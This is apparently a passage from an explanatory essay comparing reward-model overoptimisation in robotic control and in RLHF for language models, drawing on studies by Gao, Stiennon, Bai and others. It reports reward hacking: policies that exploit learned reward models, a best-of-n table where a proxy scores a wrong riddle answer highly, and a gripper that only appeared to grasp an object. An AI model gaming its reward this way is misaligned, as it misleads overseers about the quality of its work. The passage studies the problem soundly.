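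Stiennon and colleagues' reward model gave each finished summary a single score, so it could not have the fault Ibarz and colleagues suspected in Atari, where the network assigned a clip's reward to the wrong frames. Scoring whole summaries also removes most of the ambiguity that shaping introduces. Comparing two responses to the same prompt leaves only an unknown constant for that prompt, which cannot affect which response is best. Other shortcuts remain. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent for human evaluators.

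The most serious difference is the lack of a true reward. For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", Gao and colleagues published the responses that best-of-n sampling selected:

| Responses sampled | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
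| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge. The proxy model scored a tornado higher, the kind of mistake the experiment was designed to expose, but the gold model also erred, scoring the pothole above the sponge. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the gold scores followed a clean curve only when averaged over many questions. Still, HalfCheetah's formula always measures the robot's speed correctly, whereas a gold model can share the proxy's errors and so make a policy look better than it is. Gao and colleagues also note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, citing the gripper that only appeared to grasp its object as an example.

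### Whether language models have relearners

None of the RLHF experiments described here trains a language model from random weights, so the relearning failure in HalfCheetah has no exact counterpart in them. Such a test would be strange because an untrained network produces random strings of text, and a reward model that has only compared readable responses would have little basis for preferring one string to another.

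The closest language-model equivalent to training a policy from scratch is training a new policy from the same pretrained model, as Wolf and colleagues did in their restarts. Bai and colleagues likewise trained a new policy in each round. These policies are new to the reward model, but they can already write competently. Success with them shows that the reward can improve a competent policy, but leaves open whether it could train one that starts without that ability.

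Bai and colleagues provided a better test of guidance, almost by accident. Nearly all the comparisons they collected involved responses from models with 52 billion parameters, but they also used the resulting rewards to train much smaller policies, down to 13 million parameters. The smaller models' writing was unlike most of what the reward model had learned from, much as an unskilled simulated cheetah's movements are unlike a skilled one's. Training was sometimes unstable, but models less than a fiftieth of the size still improved. This suggests that a reward learned from skilled behaviour can guide a less skilled policy if that policy already has basic skills.

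A language model can also get stuck without exploiting anything. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a reward model that ranks the best response first but scores a bad response above the policy's current average. For example, the average might be 0.2, the bad response 0.5 and the best response 1. Reinforcement learning makes any response with an above-average score more likely, so the policy may drift towards the bad response and linger there. The policy then does badly by both measures, as it would with no guidance, but here a clear signal is leading it the wrong way for a while. An awkward gait with a middling learned reward could have trapped the relearners in HalfCheetah in the same way, but nobody has checked.

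### Early discovery or general problem

The case for crediting the control work rests on its 2017 and 2018 results, which showed that a policy moves away from the behaviour its reward model was trained on and can then exploit the model, and that labelling new behaviour helps. Two years later, the first language project to follow the method closely gave the same explanation and used the same remedy.

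But overoptimisation can happen without a learned reward. ROUGE is a fixed formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text. Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising for ROUGE also stopped improving summaries, sooner and at a lower quality than optimising for their learned rewards, and they cite a 2017 summarisation paper that noticed the same problem. Gao and colleagues treat overoptimisation as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likewise surveys reward learning from both fields together. On this view, control and language researchers met the same general problem, and neither needed the other to discover it.

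But Goodhart's law covers several effects, and Gao and colleagues separate them, which helps in judging the two readings. If a proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. When the two have equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy has an expected true reward only 1 point above average. This happens with any imperfect measure, but the expected true reward still rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the proxy's relation to quality weakens. For instance, longer answers might be better within the usual range of lengths but worse beyond it.

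The frozen Atari rewards and the early-label test produced that second effect, which a general warning about noisy measures would not have predicted. The idea could also have come from work with ROUGE, which can mislead an optimiser in much the same way. Even within their own field, McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the failures in HalfCheetah and Atari are the same phenomenon.
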